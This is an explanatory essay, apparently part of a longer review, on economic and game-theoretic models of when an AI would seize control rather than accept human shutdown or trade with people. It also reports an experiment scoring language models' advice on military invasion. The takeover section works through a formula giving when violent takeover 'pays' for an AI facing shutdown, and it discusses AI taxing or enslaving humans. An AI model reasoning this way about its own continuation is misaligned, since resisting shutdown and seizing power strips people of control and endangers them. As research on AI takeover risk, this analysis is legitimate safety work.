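Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, gets a similar result from a model in which humans can halt the AI's development instead of going to war. Humans halt it if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides would gain from continuing under a binding promise. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind an AI while humans can still stop it, since a stronger AI would also demand better terms for agreeing to be bound. One way might be to check that each new version of the AI would honour the old terms, but nobody yet knows how to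 verify an AI's aims reliably enough to do this.

### When a takeover would pay

Several recent papers model these choices mathematically. Nobody has observed a powerful AI choosing between a war and a deal, so the results follow from each paper's assumptions about the AI's goals and strength.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns one unit of reward in every period it keeps running. In each period there is a fixed chance that humans will shut it down for good. It can instead seize control, which costs it something once and removes the danger permanently. The AI also discounts the future, so each period's reward counts for a little less than the one before. With a discount factor γ and a chance of shutdown p, takeover pays if:

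**cost of takeover < γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))**

The first term is the value of running safely from the next period on, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, the terms are 99 and about 50.25, so it would fight if taking over meant losing less than about 48.75 periods' worth of reward. For a less patient AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, the limit is about 3.7 periods' worth. An AI that valued each period at half the one before would not fight even if it had a 50 percent chance of shutdown in each period.

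Such an AI weighs the losses from a fight, but if it is patient, it will accept very large ones. This result depends heavily on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose the patient AI would succeed only half the time and lose everything otherwise. Attempting a takeover would be worth half of 99, or 49.5, less than the 50.25 it could expect from cooperating. It would then leave humans in control even if the fight itself caused no losses.

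Saklakov also models the human response, as a game in which humans can trust the AI or try to shut it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, there is no stable peace, because humans who understood this would strike first. If attacking would leave it worse off, both sides can safely leave each other alone. An AI that cared enough about humans would be worse off if it attacked them, but Saklakov's model does not cover how to build one.

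### Giving an AI something to lose

In Saklakov's formula, takeover is never worthwhile for the AI if the chance of shutdown is zero, so humans might promise never to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that humans could make this promise believable as the AI's abilities grew. The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since the victim of a successful attack could not sue. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it if it already expected to be shut down.

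Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People could give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for one type of cancer, and courts could enforce a bargain of that size. Each trade would leave both sides a little better off, and an AI that destroyed humanity would lose all future trades. They point out that the law already gives similar rights to companies, whose goals can also conflict with other people's.

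An AI with property could also save up for a later fight, so these rights would help only if future trade were worth more to it than winning. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems strong enough to threaten humans but not strong enough to reliably defeat them. They think trade could remain worthwhile even if AI became better than people at every task. An AI's time might be so valuable in some jobs that it would gain by paying people to do others.

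In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) makes a more optimistic argument about an AI too strong to punish. Thompson imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. If it takes everything, people have less reason to produce more. Suppose taking everything would bring it 10 units now and 2 in each later period, while a tax would bring 6 every period. The tax is better for the AI if it values a unit next period at least half as much as a unit today.

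Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot flee to a rival AI that would take less, and the AI cares little about the future. Even an AI with only one chance to rob people might do better to pay them in advance, because otherwise they could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive. But avoiding the worst outcome might still leave life intolerable. Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people and keep them healthy enough to work.

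A patient AI has more reason to fight humans in Saklakov's model, where they threaten its future income, but more reason to keep them alive in Thompson's, where they produce that income. Saklakov's results therefore suggest that short-sighted AI is safer, while Thompson warns that designing AI to be short-sighted could make a powerful one more destructive. Both could be right about the same AI at different times, since it might take power to protect its future and then spare the people it still needed.

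Thompson's argument is weakest where an AI could replace people. The AI he describes can tax or rob people, but it cannot take the land and energy they use and produce the zinc itself. If it could do that more cheaply, being patient would no longer give it a reason to spare them. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to harm them less, but they would need to have something it wanted.

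Mohseni examines what happens as an AI comes to need people less. If it does not care about them, their only leverage is the output it would lose without their help and the damage they could do in a conflict. Suppose people need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that would lose 30 percent of its output without them could still gain by leaving them that tenth. If it would lose only 5 percent, it would leave them that much only if they could also destroy more than another 5 percent of its output. Even then, they might get less if the AI were the better bargainer.

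The more an AI can produce, the less a given amount of damage matters to it. If an attack would destroy a tenth of its output today, the same attack would destroy only a thousandth after output had grown a hundredfold. The Vietnamese communists never destroyed a large share of American wealth or manpower, and an AI that didn't answer to a public could ignore losses of that size.

Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that a more capable AI would depend less on humans and be less vulnerable to them. He also accepts that an AI with no use for what humans have might leave them alone. His model gives good reason to doubt that trade alone would protect people indefinitely, but it cannot predict when the protection would end.

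### What language models advise a president to do

Researchers can test how existing AI systems weigh the costs of war in hypothetical scenarios. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked language models to play the leader of a nuclear-armed power and score a proposed military intervention from 0 to 100, where 100 meant "definitely invade". The five scenarios included a preemptive war and a humanitarian intervention. Chupilkin varied seven facts in each scenario between two values, which made 128 versions per scenario. He ran all 640 versions 100 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, producing 64,000 answers.

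The average score was 34.9. It rose by 25.6 points when domestic support was 65 percent instead of 25 percent, and by 22.9 when the chance of a quick victory was at least 70 percent instead of at most 30. It fell by 8.9 points when international condemnation was universal instead of limited, and by 7.6 when at least 10,000 invading troops died in the first month instead of at most 1,000. A severe economic shock lowered it by 6.5 points and high civilian deaths by 5.7.

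These effects depend on the values Chupilkin chose. For example, a rise from 1,000 deaths to 100,000 might have mattered more than public support. Together, the four costs lowered the score by almost 29 points, more than either public support or likely victory raised it. High military deaths mattered about twice as much when the public supported the war, perhaps because scores were already low without that support.

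Chupilkin repeated the test on four other models with one scenario, a great power's invasion of a neighbour that had left its sphere of influence. The table shows how many points each fact added or removed.

| Model | Average score | High public support | High chance of victory | High military deaths | Closing window of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +26.4 | +24.9 | −5.0 | −1.2 |
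| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +6.2 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | +18.7 | −7.7 | −16.7 | +19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +13.5 | +9.4 | −5.6 | +1.8 |

The models differed greatly, although Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent" across them. GPT-4o almost never favoured invasion. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became less willing to invade when victory was likely, and the closing window affected it more than public support did. All five models are much older than the leading systems of 2026, which may answer differently.

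The experiment is useful evidence about what these models might advise a government to do, but much weaker evidence about how an AI would weigh its own losses. The prompt told each model that it led a country with a public, and the soldiers who might die were that country's, so the model itself lost nothing by choosing war. The weight it gave to public support may just reflect what people have written about presidents and wars.

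A closer test would give a model a task and let it lose something it needed for the task, such as computing time. Researchers could then vary how much the model would lose by fighting and the chance of shutdown, and see whether its choices changed as Saklakov's formula predicts.
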